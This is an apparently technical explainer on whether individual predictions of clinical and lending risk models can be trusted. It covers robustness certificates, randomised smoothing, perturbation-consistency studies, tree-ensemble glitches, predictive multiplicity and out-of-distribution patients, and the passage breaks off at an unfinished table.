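A solver starts again for each case, whereas Ji and Darwiche convert the whole forest into a logical circuit once and reuse it for every decision. They begin with a formula for each tree that is true when the tree votes for a given decision. They then combine the formulas with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order. Here it moves the true formulas ahead of the false ones, so with eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the decision.

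After further conversion, the circuit gives the exact conditions that keep one person's decision in place. For Susan, the patient in their earlier example, the conditions are

age 55 or older AND (blood type A OR overweight)

Simple arithmetic gives the smallest number of inputs that must change. Each basic condition counts as 1. Conditions joined by OR count as the sum of their numbers, because all of them have to fail. Conditions joined by AND count as the smallest of their numbers, because one failure is enough. The bracket therefore counts as 1 + 1 = 2, and the whole expression counts as 1, the smaller of 1 and 2.

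Ji and Darwiche tested this on forests for 19 public data sets, most of them with at least 50 trees and all with trees no more than four questions deep. The conversion took from half a second to 53 minutes for each possible decision, on a computer with 256 GB of memory. After that, finding every way to change a decision using the fewest inputs took less than four seconds per case on average for every data set. The average number of inputs that had to change ranged from 1.0 to 1.9. The minimum for a case proves that no mistake in fewer inputs, however large, could have changed the decision, but even when the minimum is low, changing the decision may take a large error.

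All of these proofs require access to the model itself, which a lender that buys scores from another firm may not have. They also apply only to the neighbourhood the user specified. Where exact checks are slow, the clinic can run a few hundred random draws first and skip the exact check for any case where a crossing turns up, since that case has already failed.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for models that are too large or too inaccessible for exact methods. The user adds random, normally distributed errors to the input many times, runs the model on each version, and uses the most common decision in place of the model's original one.

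The vote changes more gradually than the model does. Suppose the winning decision has probability q under errors with standard deviation σ, and someone then moves the original input by a distance r. For a given q, the move does the most damage when the boundary is flat and the input moves straight towards it. In that case the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The decision keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so it is safe for every move shorter than

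r = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

The true q is unknown, so the user estimates a lower bound from the draws. If the bound is one half or lower, the procedure abstains and returns no decision. The user should first pick the likely most common decision from a small, separate set of draws, so that it isn't chosen and tested on the same draws.

Suppose only blood pressure varies and σ is 8 mmHg. If 300 draws all leave patient B untreated, we can be 95% confident that q is at least 99%. The safe distance is then 8 × 2.33, or about 18.6 mmHg, which is correct but conservative because the true distance is 25.1 mmHg. For patient A, 10,000 draws would typically give a safe distance of about 5.0 mmHg, close to the true 5.1. A 60-year-old with a reading of exactly 150 mmHg is so close to the boundary that 10,000 draws would usually lead to an abstention, which is a natural reason to flag the case.

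The guarantee covers the vote, which may differ from the original model's decision. The two always agree for the invented formula, because its boundary is straight, but a forest's decision in a small isolated box could lose the vote. A clinic that keeps using the original decision therefore can't claim the safe distance for it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the need to change the classifier as one reason for looking for another kind of certificate.

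### A certificate from the score margin

Kalita and Singh's certificate leaves the model unchanged and needs only one model call for each new case. They developed it for image classifiers, which give each class a raw score, called a logit, and choose the class with the highest score. The logit margin γ is the gap between the two highest logits.

A small change to the image moves all the logits. Let Δ be the list of these movements, with Δ₁ for the original winner and Δ₂ for the class that overtakes it. The winner started at least γ ahead, so the other class can overtake it only by gaining at least γ:

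γ ≤ Δ₂ − Δ₁ ≤ |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²). The sum |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| is therefore at most √2 times the length of the whole list, written ‖Δ‖. This gives the inequality that links a changed decision to the margin:

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

If the margin is larger than √2 × ‖Δ‖, the decision can't have changed. On its own this is of little use, since measuring Δ means running the model on the altered image, which reveals the new decision anyway. Kalita and Singh avoid those runs by learning from other images how far the logits usually move:

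1. Take n calibration images. Apply a fixed set of small changes to each one, and record R, the largest value of √2 × ‖Δ‖ that any of the changes produces.
2. Choose an error rate β, such as 5%. Sort the values of R from smallest to largest and take number (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 999 images this is the 950th.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is larger than that value.

The method is a form of split-conformal prediction, which sets a limit on one set of data and applies it to new cases. It assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's R is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so it exceeds the 950th calibration value at most 5% of the time. If a certified image's decision changes, its R must be larger than its margin, which is itself larger than the limit. The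 probability that an image is certified and its decision changes is therefore at most 5%.

A clinic with a single threshold could use a simpler version, because a decision changes only if the patient's log-odds move at least as far as their distance from the threshold. The clinic would record the largest movement that plausible errors cause for each of 999 past patients. If the 950th smallest value were 0.3, a new patient at a distance of 0.5 would get a certificate and one at a distance of 0.1 would not. The clinic could calibrate the test and issue certificates without knowing which patients later fell ill.

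Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs, using three random seeds for each of 28 pairs of model and data set. Each run used 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 others. The six changes included a rotation of two degrees, slight blurring and a little random noise. The guarantee held in every run at all three error rates.

| Error rate allowed | Images certified | Certified and changed, average | Certified and changed, worst run |
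|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The actual rates were far below the limits because the inequality is based on the worst case, in which every movement of the logits goes directly from the winner to its closest rival. As a result, many stable images get no certificate. At the 5% level, one group of networks certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images, while another certified 63.5% of the images from a different set.

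The 5% is a share of all images, and users could easily mistake it for a share of the certified ones. With 23.2% of images certified, the guarantee would still hold if the decision changed for about a fifth of those, and with 1.2% certified, it would hold even if the decision changed for all of them. In the experiments, the decision changed for only about one certified image in a thousand, but that rate was observed for these models and isn't guaranteed. The certificate also covers only the six changes used in calibration, so it doesn't establish worst-case robustness for every input in a neighbourhood.

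Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. A clinic that starts seeing much older patients, or a lender that enters a new market, can no longer assume that the model's scores will move as they did in the calibration data. When Kalita and Singh applied the limit from clean images to corrupted ones, it certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of them, and none of those changed. This is reassuring about the corruptions they tried, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it holds for others, and they tested no tabular data. The clinic would need to repeat the calibration with its new patients.

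## Whether the search tells more than the risk score

Once the model has run, computing the score margin takes no further runs, while a search can take thousands. The search is worth running only if it finds doubtful cases that the margin misses. Some models have no such cases, but for others the margin is badly misleading.

### When the margin already has the answer

The clinic's logistic regression uses the same coefficients for every patient. If the errors also have the same standard deviation for everyone, the flip probability depends only on the gap in log-odds, so ranking patients by flip probability or by the gap gives the same order.

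Ranking scores by their distance from the threshold in percentage points gives a slightly different order from ranking them by the probability that a measurement error flips the decision. Scores of 8% and 12% are both 2 points from the clinic's 10% threshold, but if blood-pressure errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, their flip probabilities are 6% and 10%. Measuring the distances in log-odds removes the discrepancy without a search.

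The clinic could do the calculation just once. Suppose it wants to flag everyone whose flip probability is above 10%. That means a gap of less than 0.205 in log-odds, or a risk score between 8.3% and 12.0%. The clinic needs to know the size of the errors to set that range, but it can then flag patients by their scores and gains nothing by searching around each one.

### Six small changes to a photograph

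Kalita and Singh tested the same question on image classifiers, using the six mild changes they had chosen for their certificate. They gave each image a consistency score:

consistency = ½ × share of changes that keep the decision + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

They then compared how well consistency and confidence identified the network's mistakes. Confidence here is the probability that the network gives its top class. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the averages over 201 evaluations.

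| Type of network | Confidence | Consistency | Share of unchanged decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with frozen weights | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers with frozen weights | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles sharing one network | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

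Consistency did worse in every family. In the frozen networks, which were trained on other images before having only their last layer retrained, it trailed by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). It also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

A search would be most valuable for predictions that look safe, so Kalita and Singh also examined those with a confidence of at least 90%. Each run had about 600 such predictions, including 15 mistakes. The share of unchanged decisions detected these mistakes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. Consistency reached 0.692, and the ordinary margin reached 0.773.

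Their explanation starts from the inequality that links a changed decision to the margin:

1. Whether a small change flips a decision depends on the original margin and on how far the change moves the network's output.
2. The original output already contains the margin.
3. Stability can therefore help to detect mistakes only if, among images with the same original output, the wrong predictions move by different amounts from the right ones.
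4. If they don't, the best possible estimate of whether a prediction is right uses the original output alone.

To check step 3, they sorted the images into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. It hardly did. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5, the level expected by chance, in only 37 of 84 runs.

Neither the share of unchanged decisions nor the size of the movement helped. With six changes, the share can take only seven values, so it can't rank the many images whose decisions stayed the same under all six. Ten thousand draws would measure the flip probability much more finely. The size of the movement doesn't have this limit because it is continuous.

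The result was different for noisy images. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 for four kinds of noise, but was about 0.04 worse for blur. The noise had made the networks very overconfident. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of confidence and consistency on clean images only, the advantage under noise shrank to 0.009. The larger gain would be hard for a hospital to get, because it would need past records with the same kind of fault and would need to know which predictions on them were wrong.

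### Predicting flips instead of mistakes

The clinic flags patient A because a second reading might change the decision, not because the model is likely to be wrong about a heart attack. A signal can be good at finding decisions that might change even if it is poor at finding mistakes, so it is fairer to ask whether the margin already predicts which decisions will flip.

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* makes this comparison for language models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The researchers sent four such models the same requests in several forms, for instance with the columns reordered or the table in another format. In one task, the models classified 3,481 rows from ten data sets. Depending on the model, 32% to 40% of all decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table, but only 0.9% to 3.1% changed among the quarter of decisions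 with the highest confidence.

Confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 in this task, but predicted mistakes with only 0.59 to 0.74. The researchers could also reproduce the flip rates from the margin alone by assuming that a rewrite shifts each row's margin by a small random amount that hardly depends on the row. This matches the logistic regression case, where equal errors make the search redundant.

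The assumption is reasonable when an input's format changes, but less so when its value changes. An extra 5 mmHg of blood pressure may change one patient's score a lot and another's not at all, and the margin doesn't show which patient's score will change.

### A step next to the patient

Suppose the clinic uses a simple tree that gives a risk of 4% if systolic pressure is below 140 mmHg and 12% if it is 140 or higher. The threshold is still 10%. The flip probabilities below assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

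| Blood pressure | Risk score | Score margin | Change needed to cross | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 mmHg | 4% | 6 points | 30 mmHg | below 0.01% |
| 139 mmHg | 4% | 6 points | 1 mmHg | 45% |
| 141 mmHg | 12% | 2 points | just over 1 mmHg | 45% |
| 170 mmHg | 12% | 2 points | just over 30 mmHg | below 0.01% |

A patient at 139 mmHg has a wider score margin than patient B had in the logistic regression, yet an increase of 1 mmHg changes the decision. Ranking by margin would send the patient at 170 for review first, although another reading would almost certainly leave that decision unchanged. No formula based on the score can correct this, because the patients at 110 and 139 have the same score. A search can tell them apart by running the model once, at 140 mmHg.

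The example is deliberately simplified. A boosted ensemble may combine hundreds of trees, and if each adds a small step at a different pressure, the score rises almost smoothly and the margin becomes informative again. The case for searching is strongest when a single step is large enough to move a score that is well clear of the threshold to the other side.

As with the yes-or-no diabetes input, a large step may also exaggerate how quickly the true risk changes.

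### Glitches in tree ensembles

Some ensembles have a stranger fault, in which the score drops and then recovers as an input rises. Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch. They define it by three nearby inputs that differ in only one feature, where the two outer ones get the same decision and the middle one gets the other. For example, a college might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. The size of a glitch is

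magnitude = smaller of the two jumps in score / distance between the outer inputs

If a model gave 12% at 148 mmHg, 7% at 149 and 12% at 150, the smaller jump would be 5 points. Dividing that by the 2 mmHg range would give a magnitude of 2.5 points per mmHg. A model whose score never falls as any input rises has no glitches, so the clinic's logistic regression and the simple tree have none.

Chandra and colleagues find glitches by extending the mixed-integer program for nearest crossings. They include three copies of the ensemble's variables, one for each input, and require the inputs to agree on every feature except one. The solver can search the whole input space for the largest glitch, or search only near one case. The local search took less than a second per case in their tests.

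When the solver could search anywhere, all 15 of their benchmark ensembles had a glitch in at least one feature. But with features scaled from 0 to 1, a score change of only 0.001 across a feature's whole range counted as a glitch if the decision also changed. Glitches were much rarer near actual test cases. Across ten ensembles, the searches found 5,440 crossings but only 177 glitches, and three of the ensembles had none.

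Glitches are more suspicious than ordinary crossings because a reversal is harder to justify. In six of the ten ensembles, most crossings lay in neighbourhoods where the training data also contained cases with different correct answers, so a change of decision there was to be expected. The team found a glitch in a model that judges whether a breast lump is malignant, in a feature describing dents in the cells' outlines. More dents usually suggest cancer, but over a tiny range the predicted likelihood fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

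Chandra and colleagues did not compare glitches with score margins. A dip from 10.5% to 9.8% is a glitch, but a clinic that reviewed every score near 10% would catch it without the search. They showed that abrupt reversals exist in ordinary tree ensembles, but not how often a reversal affects someone whose score looks safe. They suspect that most glitches are caused by a lack of training data in some regions of the input space, but have not confirmed it.

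### Same score, different errors

The redundancy argument for logistic regression also fails if some people's data are more reliable than others'. For example, if Patient A's 145 mmHg is an average of four readings, the flip probability is only 10%. Another 60-year-old has a single reading of 141 mmHg, which is less reliable than an average of four.

| | Average of four readings | Single reading |
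|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 145 mmHg | 141 mmHg |
| Risk score | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Standard deviation of the error | 4 mmHg | 8 mmHg |
| Flip probability | 10% | 13% |

The decision is less certain for the patient with the single reading, even though that patient has the wider margin. Kalita and Singh could not have measured this benefit, because they applied changes of the same strength to every image. Their argument allows for it in principle, since cases with the same score would move by different amounts if the strength of the changes varied between cases.

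The extra information comes from knowing how each patient's pressure was measured. With a logistic regression, the clinic can use this information without a search, by rescaling each patient's margin by the standard deviation of that patient's measurement error. A tree ensemble has no such formula, so the clinic would have to draw errors of the right size for each patient. For both models, the clinic must record how many readings it took, just as a lender must record whether an income figure came from a payslip or from the applicant's memory. Without those records, the search has to assume equal errors and loses this advantage.

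### How far the inputs move the score

A search can also help set the range of scores to review. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for medical models before hospitals use them. One test makes small changes to the patients' data and measures the share of decisions that change, averaged over the types of data change. The researchers consider a model reliable enough if this share is below 5%. The following results are for boosted tree ensembles.

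| Data | AUROC for the outcome | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 0.961 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes, American health examinations | 0.964 | 2.7% |
| Heart disease, 1989 hospital data (61 test patients) | 0.867 | 7.8% |
| Diabetes, American survey | 0.839 | 1.7% |
| Heart disease, American survey | 0.836 | 1.1% |
| Readmission of diabetic patients, 130 hospitals | 0.636 | 0.04% |

The first two models rank patients about equally well, but small input changes altered more than twice as many decisions in one as in the other. Their data and outcomes also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. But Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the result of this test depends on the model, while failures involving subgroups and thresholds recurred across settings.

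The simulated patients show why a margin needs this kind of test. The threshold was 50%, and only 3.6% of patients scored between 45% and 55%. Yet adding the stronger of two levels of random noise changed 10.1% of the decisions. Reviewing only the scores in that range would therefore have missed changed decisions for at least 6.5% of all patients. The noise barely changed the patients' ranking, which Bellibatlu and colleagues take as a sign that the unstable decisions were near the boundary. If so, reviewing a wider range of scores would have caught most of them.

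A hospital can check whether it needs to run the search for every patient by estimating the flip probabilities of, say, 1,000 past patients and grouping them by similar margins in log-odds. If the flip probabilities within each group are about equal, a range of scores can replace the search and takes almost no computation. If they vary widely within a group, for example from 0.1% to 40%, the model has steps or curves that the margin doesn't show, and the search is worth running.

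### Stable errors

Neither the search nor the risk score finds a wrong prediction that has a wide margin and no nearby input that changes the decision. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, these stable errors ranged from 11% to 23% of row classifications across the four models, a wider spread than the paper's summary figures suggest. The results for Jev, a commercial model, show the difficulty in that task.

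| Jev's original decision | Share of decisions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and unchanged by every rewrite | 44% | 0.79 |
| Wrong, and unchanged by every rewrite | 23% | 0.78 |
| Right, but changed by at least one rewrite | 16% | 0.59 |
| Wrong, and changed by at least one rewrite | 18% | 0.56 |

Changeable decisions were wrong more often than stable ones, about 53% of the time compared with 34%. But a reviewer who examined every changeable decision would still miss more than half of Jev's mistakes. Jev's confidence wouldn't reveal the mistakes that remained, because it was almost the same for stable wrong decisions as for stable right ones.

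A model can be very stable and still predict poorly. The readmission model that changed only 0.04% of its decisions was also the worst at ranking patients. Its decisions were probably stable because few patients had scores near the threshold, so small input changes were unlikely to move anyone across it.

Kalita and Singh traced some stable errors to the mix of cases in the training data. Their networks classified only 57% to 66% of retinal scans correctly, yet kept 91% to 94% of their decisions when the scans were changed slightly. Scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as any others.

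They then reproduced the problem by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from a training set. The resulting network recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but on average 82% of the small changes to these images left its decision unchanged. Adjusting the network's outputs for the true mix of classes closed most of the extra gap between accuracy and consistency. The same adjustment closed about 40% of the gap in the retinal scans, so an unrepresentative mix was only part of the cause there.

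A hospital is more likely to find errors like these by comparing predictions with later outcomes in each group of patients. A lender can make this comparison only for the applicants it accepted.

### Inputs altered on purpose

The strongest evidence for searching comes from inputs that someone has altered to get a particular decision. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 image classifiers with very small changes and tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones. For the smallest attacks, consistency separated them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence did worse than guessing because the attack had made the networks more confident in the wrong class than they normally were in the right one. But a slight blur or rotation could often undo the wrong answer.

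Consistency beat confidence in all 42 runs at each of three attack sizes. But measuring how far the six changes moved the network's internal representation of an image worked better at the smallest size, scoring 0.91. Consistency's score also fell as the attacks grew, to 0.73 at the largest.

Tabular models can be manipulated this way too. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) studied foundation models that are trained in advance on artificial tables and then make predictions from labelled examples supplied with each new task. They altered inputs in data on credit, intensive care and malicious web addresses, following rules about which values can occur together. The foundation models' accuracy fell sharply, and on the credit data it fell well below that of the most robust conventional network. Inputs designed to fool a foundation model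 could also fool random forests and boosted trees. Training on altered examples helped, but not enough to match the best conventional defences.

Djilani and colleagues measured how easily the decisions could be changed, but not whether a vicinity search would detect the altered inputs. The image result may not apply to these decisions. If a person exaggerates their income to get just past a lender's limit, a small change to the input will reverse the decision, but the same is true for an honest applicant who earns that amount. A search would flag both applicants, and its result would not distinguish them.

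Anyone who knows about the check can also plan around it. If the lender accepts incomes above €30,000 and flags any decision that a 5% change in income would reverse, a false claim of €30,100 is flagged but one of €33,000 isn't. The applicant has to tell a bigger lie to avoid the flag, which may be easier to catch by other means, but the check no longer gives any warning.

The same trade-off appeared when Kalita and Singh simulated an attacker who knew their detector and tried to make the false answer stable. When the attacker put the most weight on stability, the AUROC for spotting altered images fell from 0.81 to 0.09, because the altered images had become more stable than the clean ones. But the share of attacks that changed the decision also fell, from 98% to 6%. Kalita and Singh tried only one strategy of this kind, and a better one might both change the decision and make the false answer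 stable. A lender should therefore keep the details of its check private where it can, and verify a random sample of incomes against payslips or tax records, including those of applicants whose decisions look stable.

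## Other reasons to doubt a prediction

A vicinity search finds decisions that a small change to the inputs would reverse. A prediction can also be doubtful because the outcome is uncertain, because the developers could easily have ended up with a different model, or because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Three more patients at the clinic illustrate these problems.

| Patient | Age | Systolic pressure | Risk score | Change in pressure needed to cross 10% | Reason for doubt |
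|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 145 mmHg | 9.1% | 5 mmHg up | The reading may be slightly off |
| F | 75 | 180 mmHg | 30% | 67 mmHg down | The outcome is uncertain |
| G | 70 | 166 mmHg | 20% | 41 mmHg down | Suppose the developers had only 500 patients |
| H | 25 | 180 mmHg | 3.4% | 58 mmHg up | Suppose the training data included nobody under 40 |

F, G and H are all more than five standard deviations from the boundary if blood-pressure errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. A search would flag A but not the other three.

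### An uncertain outcome

Even if the model is calibrated, F may or may not develop cardiovascular disease within ten years, and neither outcome would show that the score of 30% was wrong. A heart attack wouldn't prove A's 9.1% was too low either, since about one in 11 patients with that score will have one. A score of 50% leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible, but it is correct if half the people who receive it fall ill.

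Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call this irreducible uncertainty, as opposed to the reducible uncertainty that comes from building the model. Their model of death within 30 days of a heart attack explained about 21% of the variation in outcomes and left the rest unexplained, however stable its predictions were.

"Error" can therefore mean several things. One is a decision that turns out to be wrong in hindsight, as when the clinic treats F, who would have stayed healthy anyway. The clinic accepted many such errors when it chose its threshold, because nine in ten patients with a score of exactly 10% would not have fallen ill.

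A score can also be wrong for a group. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 9.1%, we would expect 91 cases of disease, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 73 and 109. If 150 patients fell ill, the scores were too low.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between patients' risk scores and their outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a patient like A, the squared difference is 0.83 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Even perfectly calibrated scores give an average of 0.083 for patients at 9.1% risk and 0.25 for patients at 50%, so a group may have a higher Brier score only because its outcomes are less predictable. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) therefore divide a group's Brier score by the one it would get if everyone in the group received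 the group's average risk.

It is harder to say that a score is wrong for one person. Suppose a fifth of the patients with A's age and blood pressure smoke, and that 15% of the smokers and 7.6% of the others will fall ill. The score of 9.1% is right for the whole group but too low for the smokers. Adding family history would split the groups again. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) consider an individual's "true" risk hard to postulate because no fitted model is true.

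### A model that could have come out differently

The clinic's coefficients depend on which patients the developers studied and how they fitted the formula. Other choices could have produced a model that is equally accurate overall but gives different predictions for some patients, a phenomenon known as predictive multiplicity.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of two models, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89, that make the same yes-or-no predictions. For one case, the first model predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second predicts 40%. The clinic's threshold is 10%, so only the second model's prediction would lead to treatment.

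They also searched real data for competing models, meaning models almost as accurate as the best one. For 35% of people in a breast cancer data set, 96% in one on sleep apnoea and 51% in one on rearrest, some competing model changed the risk score by at least 20 percentage points. But no single competing model changed more than 5.4% of the scores by that much in any of the three data sets. The first three percentages are larger because a different competing model could be chosen for each person, much as the worst-case test chooses the most damaging error for each input.

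Riley and Collins measure something closer to a flip probability. Their procedure, called bootstrapping, imitates the effect of collecting the data again:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original development.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
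4. Repeat these steps at least 200 times.

For each patient and threshold, they then calculate

classification instability index = new models that give a different decision from the original / all new models

Riley and colleagues applied this to the heart-attack model with a threshold of 10%. When they developed the model on 40,830 patients, the index was small except for patients whose scores were very close to 10%. They then redeveloped it on 500 of those patients, 35 of whom had died. Some patients with a score of 20% now had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold under a different model. For a patient with a score of 20%, the new models' scores ranged from about 0% to 80%, compared with 15% to 25% when the full data were used.

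The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, did not reveal how much individual predictions varied. It was 0.82 with 500 patients and 0.80 with all of them. For deep vein thrombosis, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) also reports similar performance but highly varying individual predictions.

A model's settings also matter. Riley and Collins trained random forests on data from 752 patients. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow to any depth, the new models' scores differed from the original ones by 4.7 percentage points on average. Limiting the trees to a depth of three reduced the average difference to 1.9 points.

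Bootstrapping requires the development data and the full procedure for building the model, which a clinic that buys its model may not have. It also simulates only new samples from the same population, so if the original study left out a group of patients, every bootstrap sample leaves them out too.

### Retraining on the same data

Some models come out different when they are retrained on the same data. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the cases in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume retrained each model 100 times on new samples and 100 times on the same data with different seeds, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed.

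In a simulation with known risks, all the models were between 72% and 74% accurate. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the table shows the average width of the range containing the middle 95% of each person's risk scores.

| Model and training cases | New data each time | Same data, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 500 cases | 26 points | 0 points |
| Two-layer neural network, 500 cases | 49 points | 14 points |
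| Logistic regression, 5,000 cases | 8 points | 0 points |
| Two-layer neural network, 5,000 cases | 15 points | 9 points |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new data, which is fair with 5,000 cases. With 500, the seed's effect was less than a third as large as that of new data. The zeros for logistic regression depend on the fitting method, and the range was 8 to 11 points with a method that uses random steps. The clinic can remove this source of doubt by using a standard deterministic method.

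They also measured how often two retrained models gave the same person different decisions. With 500 cases and a threshold of about 53%, two neural networks trained on different data disagreed roughly 40% of the time for people with a true risk of 40–50%. When only the random seed differed, they disagreed 6% of the time. For people with a true risk of 70–80%, the rates were 2% and 1%. These rates can't be compared directly with the classification instability index, because they compare retrained models with one another. If 20% of the models gave one decision and 80% gave the other, two models picked at random would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

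Scores can vary widely without changing the decision. On the same heart-attack data that Riley and colleagues used, the neural networks' scores varied most for high-risk patients. The decision threshold was about 7%, so much of this variation left the decision unchanged.

### Recidivism in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether people will return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used 12,016 past releases to develop and test replacements. They found 78 scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, but the weights on individual inputs varied considerably.

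The formulas agreed much more than their error rates required. Suppose each formula is wrong about 36% of people, close to the error rate in this study. Disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly, so that 36% of the formulas are wrong about each person. Two random formulas then disagree about 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46%, of the time. Singh and Castillo's exact calculation gives a minimum agreement of 53%, but the formulas agreed 91% of the time among people released in 2019. Nearly 70% of those people got the same prediction from all 78 formulas, and most of the disagreement concerned people near the decision boundary.

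This suggests that multiplicity may affect only a minority of cases, but the study covers one prison system and only linear formulas. The search also didn't find every competing formula, so the true agreement could be lower.

When the 78 formulas disagree about a person's risk, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest result, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This method was 71% accurate, compared with 65% for their earlier scoring formula, but it missed 31% of the people who returned to prison, up from 17%.

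### Patients unlike the training data

Patient H is 25, but the youngest patient in the training data was 40. The formula gives each year of age the same effect at 25 as between 40 and 75, and no data support that. H's decision is stable because the formula puts H far from the boundary, so that stability is not evidence that the formula works at 25.

A tree ensemble would have a similar problem. Training algorithms place each threshold between values that occur in the data, so no tree would have an age threshold below 40. A 25-year-old would get the same score as a 40-year-old with the same blood pressure. Changing H's age by a few years wouldn't change the score, and retraining on samples of the same patients couldn't add a threshold below 40.

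Watson-Daniels and colleagues used logistic regression to test unusual cases in artificial data. Competing models often disagreed about unusual cases near the decision boundary but much less about those far from it, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a case is familiar.

A more direct check measures the distance from the patient to the nearest patients in the training data. H's age would differ from all of theirs by at least 15 years. This shows that the score lacks support, though it could still happen to be right. Myers and colleagues note that privacy rules often prevent hospitals from obtaining the training data. If the developers publish the range of each input, a hospital can at least flag H by age, but this check would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

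Myers and colleagues developed an "unreliability score" that needs only summary statistics of the training data. They use these statistics to build a second model and measure how strongly it disagrees with the original. They tested the method on a widely used score for the risk of death within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the risk score did little better than random guessing for the 1% of patients on whom the two models disagreed most.

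The summary concludes that the training data represent these patients poorly. That is plausible, but when deaths are rare, the unreliability score also tends to be higher for patients with a high predicted risk. Some of the 1% may be hard to predict for other reasons.

For comparison, Myers and colleagues tried a "trust score", which divides a patient's distance from training cases with the other outcome by their distance from cases with the predicted outcome. The 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores had prediction errors similar to everyone else's. This doesn't rule out using distance to identify unfamiliar patients, because the trust score doesn't measure how unusual a patient is. Someone who is one unit from both groups gets the same score as someone who is ten units from both.

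### Which check finds which doubt

| Reason for doubt | Change the input | Retrain the model | Measure distance from the data | Check calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: imprecise input | Yes | Only because A is near the threshold | No | No |
| F: uncertain outcome | No | No | No | No, but it shows whether to take the 30% at face value |
| G: unstable model | Only near the threshold | Yes | Sometimes | Not for one patient |
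| H: unfamiliar patient | No | Sometimes | Yes | Only with outcomes for many similar patients |

Calibration can't rule out multiplicity, because calibrated models can give conflicting predictions, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. In the earlier smoking example, a model that ignores smoking gives A 9.1%, and one that includes it gives 15% if A smokes and 7.6% if not. Both models are calibrated, but they lead to different decisions if A smokes.

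Changing the input and retraining the model often flag the same patients. In a logistic regression, an input error and a change in the coefficients both move a patient's log-odds, so either can change the decision for a patient whose log-odds are close to the threshold. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research and combines both kinds of evidence to decide which predictions an expert should review.

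The results differ when one kind of movement is much larger than the other. Blood-pressure errors move the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.16. Suppose G has an instability index of 17%, in line with the heart-attack model built from 500 patients. If the movements behind that index are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.86. This standard deviation usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 40,830 patients it would be about 0.095.

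| | Patient A | Patient G |
|---|---|---|
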